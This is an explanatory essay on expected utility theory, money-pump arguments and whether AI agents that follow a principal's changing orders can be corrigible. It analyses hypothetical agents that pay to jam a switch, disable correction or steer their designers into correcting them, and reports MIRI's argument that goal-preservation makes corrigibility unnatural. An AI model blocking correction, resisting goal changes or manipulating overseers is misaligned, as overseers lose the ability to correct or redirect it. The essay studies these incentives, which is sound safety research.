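# Coherence arguments and agents whose preferences follow a principal's commands

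## Preferences, expected utility and money pumps

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its actions will bring about. Economists and philosophers developed it with people in mind. Since about 2007, writers on AI safety have also used it to guess what very capable AI systems will be like, mostly through coherence arguments. According to these arguments, an agent whose preferences violate one of the theory's axioms will, in some situations, throw away things it values. The reasoning is that a capable agent would not do that, so it will end up with preferences that fit the theory.

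This reasoning makes trouble for some proposals for safe AI, in which a system takes its aims from a principal, the person or group whose instructions it should follow. If the principal asks for tea, the system wants tea fetched. If the principal switches to coffee, the system wants coffee fetched and no longer cares about the tea. Designers hope that such a system will be corrigible, meaning that it will let its principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down, and will not manipulate the principal's choice. But an agent that wants one thing in the morning and the opposite in the afternoon seems, at first sight, to have the kind of inconsistent preferences that coherence arguments are about.

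### Preferences, lotteries and the four axioms

To prefer X to Y is to rank X above Y, and so to choose X when both are on offer. An outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery gives a probability to each possible outcome, so a sure apple is a lottery with one outcome and a coin toss for an apple or a pear is a lottery with two. To find the expected utility of a lottery L, give each outcome o a number u(o), its utility, multiply by its probability p(o), and add up:

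EU(L) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

Suppose an agent's utilities are 10 for an apple, 6 for a pear and 0 for nothing. A coin toss between an apple and nothing has an expected utility of 5, so an expected-utility maximizer would rather have a pear for certain. The numbers represent how much the agent wants each thing, which need not match its monetary value.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated conditions under which an agent's preferences fit this formula. The usual modern list has four conditions. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a short book, defends all four and gives an everyday example of violating each.

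- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and does not find them equally good either, violates it.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, likes X at least as much as Z. A coffee drinker who cannot taste one extra lump of sugar may be indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, and still prefer three to one.
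- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third thing into two lotteries does not change which of them the agent prefers. Many people would take $1 million for sure over an even chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is just the first with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both sides.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z beats Y when the chance of X is high enough, and loses to Y when it is low enough. Someone violates this who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would refuse any risk of death, however small, for the second bar.

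As Thornley (2023) shows in *There are no coherence theorems*, completeness is a real restriction, even though an agent that faces two options has to do something. Completeness forbids preference gaps, in which an agent has no preference between two options and still has none when one of them gets slightly better. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes the agent prefer it. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may well still have none after a dollar is added to the egg.

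### The fruit pump

The simplest preferences that cost an agent money form a cycle. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and 30 coins, and would pay 1 coin to act on any of these preferences.

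| Trade | Agent gives | Agent gets | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | apple | 30 |
| 1 | apple and 1 coin | quince | 29 |
| 2 | quince and 1 coin | pear | 28 |
| 3 | pear and 1 coin | apple | 27 |

The agent has its apple back and is 3 coins poorer. After ten rounds it has the apple and no coins. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own ranking. No utilities could represent these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

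An agent with some foresight would not fall for this version. If it knows that exactly three offers are coming, it can reason backwards. It would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave it with an apple and 3 coins fewer. It would rather keep the quince, so it makes only the first trade, paying 1 coin for a fruit it prefers to the apple it began with.

Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The agent starts with the apple, and the trader first asks for 1 coin to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader offers a free swap of the apple for a pear. If it refuses that too, the trader offers a free swap of the apple for a quince. The agent again reasons backwards. It would take the quince at the last step, so at the middle step it is really choosing between a pear and a quince, and it would take the pear. At the first step it is therefore really choosing between the apple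 minus a coin and a pear. It prefers the apple minus a coin, so it pays, even though it could have kept both the apple and the coin by refusing all three offers.

The rearranged pump works only under three assumptions. First, the agent has to care about coins, since, as Gustafsson says, there is nothing irrational about losing money one does not want. Second, it has to choose at each step by looking only at the options it can still reach, ignoring what it turned down earlier and any plan it made. An agent that stuck to a plan of refusing every offer would keep its coin, but Gustafsson replies that this would mean choosing something it disprefers at the moment of choice, which is itself irrational. Third, the agent's preferences have to stay the same from the first offer to the last. This is easy to grant in the fruit case, but it is the most doubtful of the three assumptions for an agent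 that takes orders.

### Theorem, argument and prediction

Discussions of AI often run three claims together under the word "coherence", and each needs a different kind of support.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a representation theorem, which states that an agent satisfies their four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Nobody disputes the proof. The theorem shows only that one can describe the agent's preferences in this way. It does not involve trades or losses, and it does not require the agent to calculate anything.

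According to the money-pump argument, by contrast, violating an axiom exposes an agent to a loss. This argument needs premises about how agents choose over time, such as the ones behind the rearranged fruit pump. Some of Gustafsson's arguments also depend on others. The argument for completeness does not depend on the others, the one for transitivity assumes completeness, and the one for independence assumes both. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump, in which the candy-bar eater would pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however tiny the risk. That may be strange, but the payment does remove a risk. The case against pure cycles like the fruit one is stronger, since the pump against them does not assume completeness.

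Gustafsson's book does not predict that capable agents will come to satisfy the axioms. It is about what rationality requires, and for that purpose a merely possible loss is enough. A forecast about real machines depends a good deal on whether they will ever meet such a fruit trader. AI Impacts points out that even an agent that does lose coins will change only if it notices the problem, minds it and has the power to alter its own preferences.

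All three claims depend on what counts as an outcome. Any history of behaviour fits some utility function, because one can always write a function that ranks that history highest. AI Impacts credits this observation to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. If "an apple" and "an apple I could have kept for free" are different outcomes, the fruit agent's preferences may not be cyclic. To block this defence, *Money-Pump Arguments* treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. This rule settles the apple case fairly easily, but its implications are much less clear for "tea, when the order was tea" and "tea, when the order was coffee". If those count as different outcomes, much of an obedient agent's apparent inconsistency disappears.

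### The quarrel over "coherence theorems"

In the Arbital essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asks why an artificial intelligence would care that expected utility is popular among academics. He answers with a large family of theorems that he says show that an agent which avoids plainly self-defeating behaviour must look like an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley's post argues against this answer.

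Thornley states the coherence argument as two premises. The first is that there are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is one that does worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist and goes through the candidates one at a time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and its relatives by Savage and by Bolker and Jeffrey do not mention dominated strategies. Cox's theorem and the Dutch book arguments (which show that certain degrees of belief lead an agent to accept bets it is sure to lose on) constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies,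 but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. The remaining candidates are the money-pump arguments, which rest on premises one can reject. Thornley rejects a premise needed for the money pump against preference gaps.

Several readers objected, mainly to the title. Shah answered that every theorem has conditions, and offered a small coherence theorem. Let A(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y, and suppose that no round trip extracts a positive total from the agent. Then if A(x, y) and A(y, z) are both above zero, A(z, x) must be below zero, since otherwise going from x to y to z and back to x would extract a positive total. The fruit agent violates this condition because it pays 1 for each of the three moves. Shah acknowledged that using this notation means assuming that preferences are complete, because A returns a number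 for every pair of situations, and that they never change, because A doesn't depend on time. Thornley accepted the theorem but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than requiring the agent to maximize expected utility.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter, called the title wrong. Habryka wrote that by the same reasoning, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting because Arrow's assumptions do not always hold. Habryka also found the completeness axiom reasonable and asked for a concrete example of a powerful, useful system that violates it. Jan Kulveit disagreed, arguing that no real agent has complete preferences because all computation uses resources. Habryka granted this and added that no real agent is a perfect Bayesian either.

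Later posts tried to improve on the list of old results. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim precisely and proves that it is false in general. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, johnswentworth (2024) gives a positive result for a very simple setting, in which each action has only one possible outcome and the agent cares only about the state of the world at one final time.

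Much of this dispute is about a word. Thornley and Shah agreed that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies must be representable as an expected-utility maximizer, and Shah agreed that such theorems alone are not enough to argue that AI is dangerous. The critics are right that these theorems are relevant, but the theorems apply only when their conditions hold. An agent that follows changing orders may violate two of those conditions, because it may be unable to compare every pair of options and its preferences may change.

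### When preferences change

The four axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single moment, so an agent can satisfy them all on Tuesday and again on Wednesday with a different ranking. This can lead to dynamic inconsistency, where an agent ranks the same future options differently at different times and so abandons an earlier plan. LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives the example of someone who decides on Tuesday that, if they buy whisky the next day, they should not drink it before the weekend, however tempted they are. On Wednesday they buy it and drink it at once. Not every change in behaviour is dynamically inconsistent. A smoker who quits on learning that smoking causes cancer has new information, and someone who skips a swim on Tuesday and goes on Wednesday may just be less tired.

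An order-tracking agent, which adopts a new ranking of outcomes whenever its orders change, does not fit these categories well. Suppose its principal tells it to favour apples over pears on Monday, pears over quinces on Tuesday and quinces over apples on Wednesday. Each day's ranking can be transitive, but the three days' choices together look like a preference cycle.

Such an agent may not be making a mistake. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares the victim of a money pump to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where two people who each choose sensibly end up with a result that both like less than one they could have reached together. We do not call either player irrational. Gustafsson answers that the players have different preferences, while the person in a money pump has the same preferences throughout, so they should be able to coordinate with their later self. That is a fair answer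 for the fruit agent, but not for an agent whose morning and afternoon rankings differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* makes a related exception for people so fragmented over time that they have no lasting concerns. For them, inconsistent choices may be inevitable, and the puzzling cases are those of people whose choices serve their lasting concerns badly.

An order-tracking agent's orders do not determine whether it has any lasting concerns. An order to fetch tea ranks outcomes with tea above outcomes without it, but it does not rank being ordered to fetch tea and doing so against being ordered to fetch coffee and doing so. So one has to ask of each design whether an agent that follows changing orders violates an axiom, whether doing so leaves it worse off (and according to which of its rankings), and whether that loss would give it a reason to become a different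 kind of agent.

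## A robot sent left and right by turns

A commenter on a post by the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner described an agent that is about as simple as an order-tracking agent can be. A robot moves along a hallway that has a switch with two positions, R and L. The robot wants to be at the right end of the hallway when the switch reads R and at the left end when it reads L. Flipping the switch changes what the robot wants but teaches it nothing, because the robot does not treat the switch as a clue to which end is really better.

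The commenter gave no numbers, but adding some makes the losses easy to count. Suppose the robot values the end named by the current order at 10 units and the other end at 0. From the middle of the hallway, going right subtracts 1 unit and going left subtracts 4 (perhaps because the floor slopes). Each reversal subtracts 1 more unit because the robot has to turn round and cover the same ground again. If nobody touches the switch, the robot nets 9 units under R and 6 under L. Assume for now that the robot treats the current order as the last one it will get, and that it cannot reach the switch itself.

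The principal sets the switch to R, changes it to L once the robot has set off, and then changes it back.

| Switch | What the robot does | Units wasted so far |
|---|---|---|
| R | sets off from the middle, heading right | 0 |
| L | turns round and heads left | 1 |
| R | turns round again and passes the middle, heading right | 2 |

The robot is now in the same place, facing the same way, and under the same order as at the start, but it has lost 2 units. It will finish with 7 units instead of 9. It would lose another 2 with another pair of flips.

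### Why no ranking of positions fits

If we tried to explain this behaviour with a single utility function over positions, the right end would have some utility r and the left end some utility l, regardless of the switch's setting.

After the first flip, the robot can carry on to the right and get r − 1, or turn round and get l − 5 (losing 4 for the trip and 1 for the reversal). It turns round, so l − 5 must be at least r − 1, which means the left end is worth at least 4 more than the right end. After the second flip, the robot can carry on to the left and get l − 4, or turn round and get r − 2. It turns round again, so r − 2 must be at least l − 4. The left end can then be worth at most 2 more than the right end, so no values of l and r satisfy both conditions.

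The commenter compared maximizing a function of position to always moving downhill, which can never bring you back to where you were. The person who first thought of the argument then joined the thread and stated a narrow conclusion, that no agent can repeatedly accept correction while maximizing one unchanging utility function over states of the world. But an agent could accept correction by getting a new utility function each time. The hallway robot does this, and at any moment its preferences satisfy all four axioms.

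### Whether the robot is a money pump

The robot's loop resembles the fruit agent's because the robot prefers each step when it takes it. After the first flip, turning round gets it 5 units, while carrying on would get it −1. After the second, turning round gets it 8 instead of −4. The loop as a whole is also a waste by both of its rankings. By the R ranking, the robot ends with 7 but would have had 9 if it had ignored both flips. By the L ranking, it finishes at the wrong end either way, but with −3 instead of −1.

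Even so, this is not a money pump in the sense of *Money-Pump Arguments*, because the robot's preferences change along the way. The fruit agent has all three of its clashing preferences before the trader arrives, whereas the hallway robot never prefers left to right and right to left at the same time. Gustafsson also requires that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, since an agent can lose to someone who knows more without being irrational. When the switch first went to L, the robot did not know that the switch would go back, and turning round was the right choice given what it knew and the ranking it had.

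A money pump is meant to show that a set of preferences is irrational. Gustafsson assumes that if a combination of preferences forces an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then that combination is irrational everywhere. This assumption is hard to apply to the robot, because its R ranking and its L ranking are each unobjectionable. The trouble comes from holding one after the other, and the assumption covers only preferences held at the same time.

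Shah's small theorem about round trips, in the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, has the same limit, since its payment function does not change over time. Under L, the robot would give up as much as 7 units to go left instead of right, and under R, as much as 13 to go right instead of left. An agent with both numbers in a single function could be pumped for 20 units a round. The robot has a separate function for each order, and neither function allows a pump.

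A stranger who controlled the switch and could charge the robot for turning round could still drain almost 20 units from it with every pair of flips, including the 2 it wastes. But this loss does not imply that the robot's preferences were defective at any moment. When the principal flips the switch, any loss to the principal from the flips also matters.

No coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function, as the blog post *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) points out. The post does expect very capable agents to keep theirs, because the better an agent is at getting what it wants, the more it stands to lose if its goals change. That may well be right, but it is a claim about incentives and does not follow from the axioms.

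### Making the order part of the outcome

One can also describe the robot as having preferences that never change, by defining an outcome as the order in force together with the end the robot reaches.

| | Right end | Left end |
|---|---|---|
| Order R | 10 | 0 |
| Order L | 0 | 10 |

A robot that maximizes the number in this table, minus the units it uses, moves exactly like the order-tracking robot as long as neither can affect the switch. Its choices no longer form a cycle, because choosing "left under L" over "right under L" doesn't conflict with later choosing "right under R" over "left under R". The robot still uses up the 2 units, just as a taxi driver burns petrol when a passenger changes the destination twice.

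Ordinary obedience often has this structure. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. Thorstad's natural explanation is that preferences can be conditional as well as unconditional. The dog prefers eating the thing to not eating it, but prefers to drop it if asked.

The robot's movements do not determine the whole table, though. Adding 100 to both numbers in the L row would not change its behavior, because all its choices so far are between two numbers in the same row. Neither the orders nor the trips up and down the hallway reveal the cross-order comparison, which is how the rows compare with each other. A robot that could reach the switch would have to compare the rows. One can build a robot with a table like this as its fixed aim, but then somebody has to choose the numbers.

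One worry about redescribing outcomes is that it lets any behaviour count as maximizing utility. Shah shows how in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let a be an action. Set U(h, a) = 1 if the agent's policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. Over ten steps the agent scores 10, and anything that behaved differently would score less. By this method the hallway robot maximizes utility, but so do a robot that always goes to the wrong end and the fruit agent as it hands over its coins.

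The recipe works partly because it involves no chance. Most of the axioms are about lotteries, and in a world without lotteries they require little more than transitivity, which is trivial to satisfy when one only sees an agent choose one history over the others. Shah later agreed that calling a system an expected-utility maximizer is meaningful if one also knows what it would have done in other circumstances, but still held that coherence arguments do not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions to allow.

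*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* shows how hard it is to find the right restriction. Its example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may just prefer travelling in a circle. If outcomes are momentary states of the world, the trip looks like a waste of $150, except that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state, since they are older, have new memories and may be sunburnt. Ignoring such details and counting only momentary states would exclude some sensible aims. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no momentary state need show whether that has happened. Another example, which the post credits to Shah, is a musician who wants to play a whole song and would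 not be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against the conclusion that any behaviour can count as coherent. Someone who pays for a trip to Paris and back ends up at home with less money, but they haven't been money-pumped, because they wanted the trip. But behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a want that would make sense of it. The agent has to actually have that want. This seems right, and it means that we can't tell whether the pairs in the table fairly describe a robot by watching it walk up and down, because we have to know what its designers built it to care about.

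Gustafsson's indifference rule for telling outcomes apart is fairly favorable to the robot. *Money-Pump Arguments* applies it to a person who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, but who would go mountaineering if the only alternative were staying at home, because staying would then be cowardly. Gustafsson thinks such a person may rationally care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that a different alternative was on offer. "Left under L" and "left under R" differ in whether the robot obeyed. If rationality allows a person to care about cowardice, it is hard to see why it would forbid a robot to care about obedience. "An apple I could have kept for free" differs from any other apple only in what alternative was on offer.

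Thornley replies to the redescription problem that a coherence argument predicts nothing until someone specifies the objects of preference, meaning the things the agent ranks. Theorems differ in which objects they use. In the toy theorem by johnswentworth, the agent ranks states of the world at one final time. Thornley's own theorem about shutdown, which Thorstad examines, lets the agent rank whole histories but assumes it is indifferent between histories that differ only in whether it left the shutdown button alone, tried to prevent someone from pressing it, or tried to press it. Given this and some more familiar assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. Without the indifference assumption, an agent might just dislike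 tampering with buttons. Much of the theorem's force therefore comes from ruling out that dislike in advance, and whether it is fair to do so depends on the machine.

### Turner's result about final states

Turner's post, which prompted the hallway example, also fixes the objects of preference and reaches a definite result. In it, an agent starts at B, the middle of three places called A, B and C, and is rewarded only for where it is after ten time steps. If its first action is to disable correction, it can move freely. Otherwise its designers replace its policy with one that walks to A. Unlike the hallway robot, this agent foresees the correction and judges it by the rewards it started with.

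An agent's optimal policies are the ones that earn it the most reward. Turner calls an agent weakly corrigible if at least one of its optimal policies leaves correction enabled, and strictly corrigible if all of them do.

Suppose first that the reward may depend on whether the agent allowed correction as well as on where it ends up. The four possible endings are then A with correction, and A, B or C without it. Four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to these endings in 24 ways. Allowing correction is strictly optimal only when "A with correction" gets the 10, which happens in 6 of the 24 cases. If two endings tie for the highest reward, allowing correction is never strictly optimal. So for any set of rewards, at most 1/4 of the permutations make the agent strictly corrigible. With n places instead of three, the limit is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks as the number of places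 grows.

If the reward depends only on the place, strict corrigibility is impossible, because an agent that disables correction can walk to A by itself. When the three rewards differ, the agent is weakly corrigible only if A has the highest reward, which is the case in a third of the permutations. Turner later added that this makes the correction rather pointless, since an agent that is content to have its designers send it to A wanted to go there anyway.

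A principal normally wants to be able to send the agent to any of the places. If rewards depend only on the place, an agent that is even weakly corrigible towards A, B and C must value each of them at least as much as the others. All three rewards must then be equal, and the agent has no reason to do anything. If the reward may also depend on correction, the designers can avoid this by making every ending with correction worth more than every ending without it. The agent is then strictly corrigible whichever place they choose. But it also has a reason to steer the designers, by talking them into correcting it when they would otherwise have left it alone. Likewise, a hallway robot that got 20 extra units whenever its order changed would never block a flip of the switch, but it would have a reason to get someone to flip it.

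Turner traced the difficulty to the fact that a ranking of final states stays the same however the surroundings change. Attainable utility preservation partly avoids this by adding a penalty to the agent's reward for changing what it is able to achieve, compared with doing nothing. If doing nothing would lead to a correction towards A, the agent is penalized for avoiding that correction, and the same applies to C. The agent therefore gets something from its surroundings about what people want from it. Turner did not consider this a solution, since it encourages the agent to accept shutdown only in a fairly narrow range of situations.

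The figure of 1/4 is a count over ways of shuffling rewards, not a probability, since nobody designs a machine by shuffling rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) criticizes the use of related theorems by Turner and colleagues to predict that AI systems will seek power. Thorstad argues that a thing may help with a great many goals without agents being likely to pursue it by any means. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Similarly, disabling correction may bring more reward under most shuffles while the agents that people build have some regard for their principals. Turner has since become harsher about the post than most of its critics. In a note from May 2023, Turner still considers its narrow technical claims correct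 but calls it practically irrelevant to alignment, because real systems do not follow optimal policies and rewards in training adjust a system's behaviour without becoming its goals.

Another commenter, the researcher Koen Holtman, objected to the scope of the proof. For an agent that acts over many steps, an "outcome" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense can be either the final state or the whole course of events, and Holtman argued that the proof works only for the final state. On this reading, Turner showed that a utility function that depends only on the final state cannot always make an agent corrigible. The function may also need to depend on how the agent reached that state, including whether it disabled anything. Turner had called a penalty on the disabling action a "hacky prohibition". Holtman replied that the proof suggests such prohibitions may be necessary, and that this is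 unsurprising if corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods and not about the final state.

Holtman's reading fits the mathematics better than the claim that corrigibility is incoherent, and Turner did not defend the strongest form of that claim. When a reader proposed retitling the post to say that corrigibility is *never* coherent, Turner answered that it had covered only one particular environment. Turner also relayed a utility function over histories of actions that mostly solves the three-place problem. It rules out policies that disable correction and otherwise rewards the final state as before. The agent then leaves correction on and has no incentive to get itself corrected. But the function gives the agent no reason to avoid manipulating its designers when doing so would lead to an equally good final state.

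## A robot that expects its orders to change

So far the hallway robot has treated each order as final and has had no way to reach the switch. Suppose it now learns that orders change, and finds that it can jam the switch for a fee. It stands in the middle of the hallway under order R and assigns a 50% chance to order L arriving before it sets off.

An order-tracking robot ranks everything by the order in force, including what it will do under later orders. If the switch stays at R, it will go right and net 9 units. If the switch goes to L, it will go left, and by the R ranking that trip is worth −4, since it uses up 4 units to reach an end worth nothing. Leaving the switch alone is therefore worth

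0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−4) = 2.5

Jamming the switch guarantees the right end, which is worth 9 − 2 = 7 after the fee of 2 units. The robot therefore jams it, and would do so for any fee below 6.5. In general, if the chance of order L is p, leaving the switch alone is worth 9 − 13p, so the robot will accept a fee of up to 13p for blocking. Blocking means stopping the principal from giving a new order, or stopping itself from receiving or acting on one. If the chance of a new order is only 1%, the robot will still accept a fee of up to 0.13 units to block it.

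The robot makes no mistake here, since its preferences under R satisfy all four axioms and it correctly predicts its later behaviour. It foresees dynamic inconsistency, in that it now wants its later self to go right, but that later self may want to go left.

### Spendthrifts and addicts

Economists studied this problem in people long before it was raised for robots. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over the coming years and can reconsider the plan at any time. The person gives each year a weight that depends on how far away it is. Suppose the weights are 1 for the present year, 0.5 for the next and 0.4 for the one after. In 1956, the year 1957 counts 1.25 times as much as 1958. In 1957, it counts twice as much as 1958, so the person consumes more that year than planned, even though nothing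 unexpected has happened. Strotz proved that the person will keep to such a plan only if the weights shrink by the same proportion each year, as in 1, 0.5, 0.25.

A rational person will take a coming change of mind into account, but Strotz did not think it rational to stick to an old plan just because it was once the best one. Someone who doesn't foresee the change ends up a spendthrift, while someone who does can precommit, by removing later options or attaching a penalty to them, or can settle for the best plan they will actually carry out. Strotz's examples of precommitment include insurance policies and Christmas savings clubs, which people join despite the poor returns.

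Strotz also asked why people do not precommit more often. His answer was that they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, so they will give something up to keep their options open. The hallway robot lacks this reason because it does not treat the switch as evidence about which end is better. Under R, it therefore expects to gain nothing from staying free to go left.

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond reduced the problem to a very small example, which Lotito works through in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. Someone is wondering whether to try an addictive drug. Their first choice is to take it while it is harmless and then stop, their second is never to take it, and their last is to become an addict. But once they have started, they will be addicted and will prefer carrying on to stopping. A robot that is certain to receive order L ranks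 its options in the same way. Its first choice is to go right without paying for the switch (9 units), its second is to jam the switch (7), and its last is to end up going left (−4).

According to Lotito, Hammond deliberately ignored where a change of taste comes from and looked only at the reversal. This makes the analysis general, but the source of the change matters for the robot. Most of us side with the person who has not yet taken the drug, and we have reasons besides their ranking coming first, such as the damage to their health. When a principal changes an order, the later ranking is often better, because the principal has noticed a mistake. The two cases have the same formal description, so we can't use it to decide which ranking should win.

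### Three ways to respond

The literature describes three ways in which an agent can deal with a foreseeable reversal, and each gives us a different robot.

A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without considering whether it will carry the plan out. The naive robot's best plan is to leave the switch alone and go right for 9 units, so it will not give up 2 units to jam it. If order L arrives, the robot drops the plan and obeys by going left, but it can be wasteful. Suppose the order may come just after the robot would normally set off, and the robot could wait for it without losing anything. The naive robot sees no reason to wait. If L then comes, it uses up a unit turning round, which is a loss under either ranking.

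A sophisticated chooser works backwards from what it will later do and picks the best plan among those it will actually follow. The sophisticated robot knows that it would abandon the plan "leave the switch alone and go right whatever happens" under L, so it rules that plan out. That leaves a choice between 2.5 and 7, so it jams the switch.

A penalty, Strotz's other form of precommitment, would also work. Under L, going left nets 6 units and going right nets −1. If the robot could arrange to lose more than 7 units for going left, its later self would still go right and would never incur the penalty. The principal could test the switch and find that it worked perfectly, and the robot's preferences would change as designed, but the new order would not affect where the robot went.

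The sophisticated robot's foresight is a problem only when the robot can block the order it foresees. If it can't, it serves its principal better than the naive robot does, because it waits for the order, obeys it and saves the unit that the naive robot spends on turning round.

A resolute chooser also picks the plan that looks best at the start, but then carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in a 1990 book, chiefly for agents whose attitudes to risk violate the independence axiom. In Hammond's example, the resolute person tries the drug and then stops. The resolute robot leaves the switch alone, and if order L arrives, it goes right.

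With a fee of 2 units and an even chance of order L, the three robots do as follows.

| Robot | At the start | If the principal wants L | Average by the R ranking | Average by what the principal wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | leaves the switch alone | goes left | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Sophisticated | pays 2 to jam the switch | goes right | 7 | 2 |
| Resolute | leaves the switch alone | goes right | 9 | 4 |

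Sophisticated and resolute choice are the standard solutions to dynamic inconsistency, but here both remove the robot's deference. They make its behaviour consistent by ensuring that it carries out the plan it made under R, so order L has no effect. The naive robot does worst of the three by the R ranking, but it is the only one that obeys, and it best satisfies the principal's wishes.

The last column averages units under R with units under L, which assumes that a unit counts the same to the principal under either order. The orders do not supply this assumption. Strotz ran into the same difficulty with people. Strotz wrote that a person over time is like a series of different people, so asking which plan is best for all of them means comparing one person's welfare with another's. Strotz imagined brothers who live off an estate. The eldest dies each year, and the eldest survivor decides how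 to share out the income. Each eldest brother has reason to set up a trust that the next cannot revoke, which is much like a jammed switch, or to favour some of his brothers heavily while he still can. We would not call this a defect in any one brother's preferences.

*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports a laboratory experiment in which very few people behaved like the sophisticated robot. Most were either naive or resolute, with slightly more of them naive. This is weak evidence about machines, which may be much better at predicting their own behavior.

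### What resolute choice gives up

A resolute agent lets its past decide what it does now. This violates decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, not on those it has passed by. The rearranged fruit pump relied on this principle. An order-tracking robot satisfies it because the robot follows the order currently in force. After the switch goes to L, the robot compares the two ends by the L ranking and ignores its earlier plan.

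The principle can be disputed. The economist Mark Machina described a mother with one treat and two children. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply choose. If the daughter wins the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, even though the son could still have it. Machina concluded that risks an agent has already run can matter to what it should do next. *Money-Pump Arguments* replies that a treat given fairly is a different outcome from a treat given unfairly, so the mother's choice depends only on the outcomes still open to her. That reply seems good in her case, but it is harder to find a similar difference for the resolute robot, unless the robot cares about having stuck to its plans.

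Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. The versions that matter most for the robot change more than its willpower. On one version, adopting a plan makes an agent prefer to carry it out. A robot that worked like this would still favour the right end after order L, so it would no longer be order-tracking. On another version, adopting a plan removes the agent's ability to depart from it. Gustafsson objects that this is an extra option at the start, like Odysseus having himself tied to the mast, and that the agent may have to give something up to take it. In the hallway, this option is the same as blocking.

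The best-known defence of resoluteness comes from McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. By the afternoon you will already have the money or not, so you will have no reason to drink. Because you can foresee this, you may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves their concerns, even when it calls for a particular action that does not. Someone who can stick to a plan can form the intention, receive the million dollars, and then drink the toxin.

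In Kavka's puzzle, the person at midnight and the person in the afternoon both want the million, but the robot under R and the robot under L share no such gain. When order L arrives, sticking to the first plan gives up 7 units by the L ranking, and the robot under L got nothing in return. So Gauthier and McClennen's defence does not justify disobedience here. It works better if the principal flips the switch to L and then back to R, because ignoring both flips would have saved the robot 2 units by either ranking. But the robot would have to know that the second flip was coming.

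Michael Bratman, another philosopher who defends sticking to plans, gives weight to how the agent will see things when the plan is finished. On this view, a person saving for retirement should resist spending the money because they would regret it later. The same test favours obedience in the hallway. A robot that switches to the left end under L will not regret it so long as L stays in force, while one that keeps going right will arrive wishing it had turned round.

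### The case that corrigibility is "anti-natural"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue that we should expect something like the switch-jamming robot by default. The 2025 LessWrong post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprints their argument from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Part of the case is that nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to keep that goal. An AI that wants as many titanium cubes as possible has a reason to keep wanting them, because there will be more cubes if there are agents that want cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare giving up a goal to taking a pill that would make you want to murder people. Your later self might enjoy the murders, but you would refuse the pill because you object to the murders themselves.

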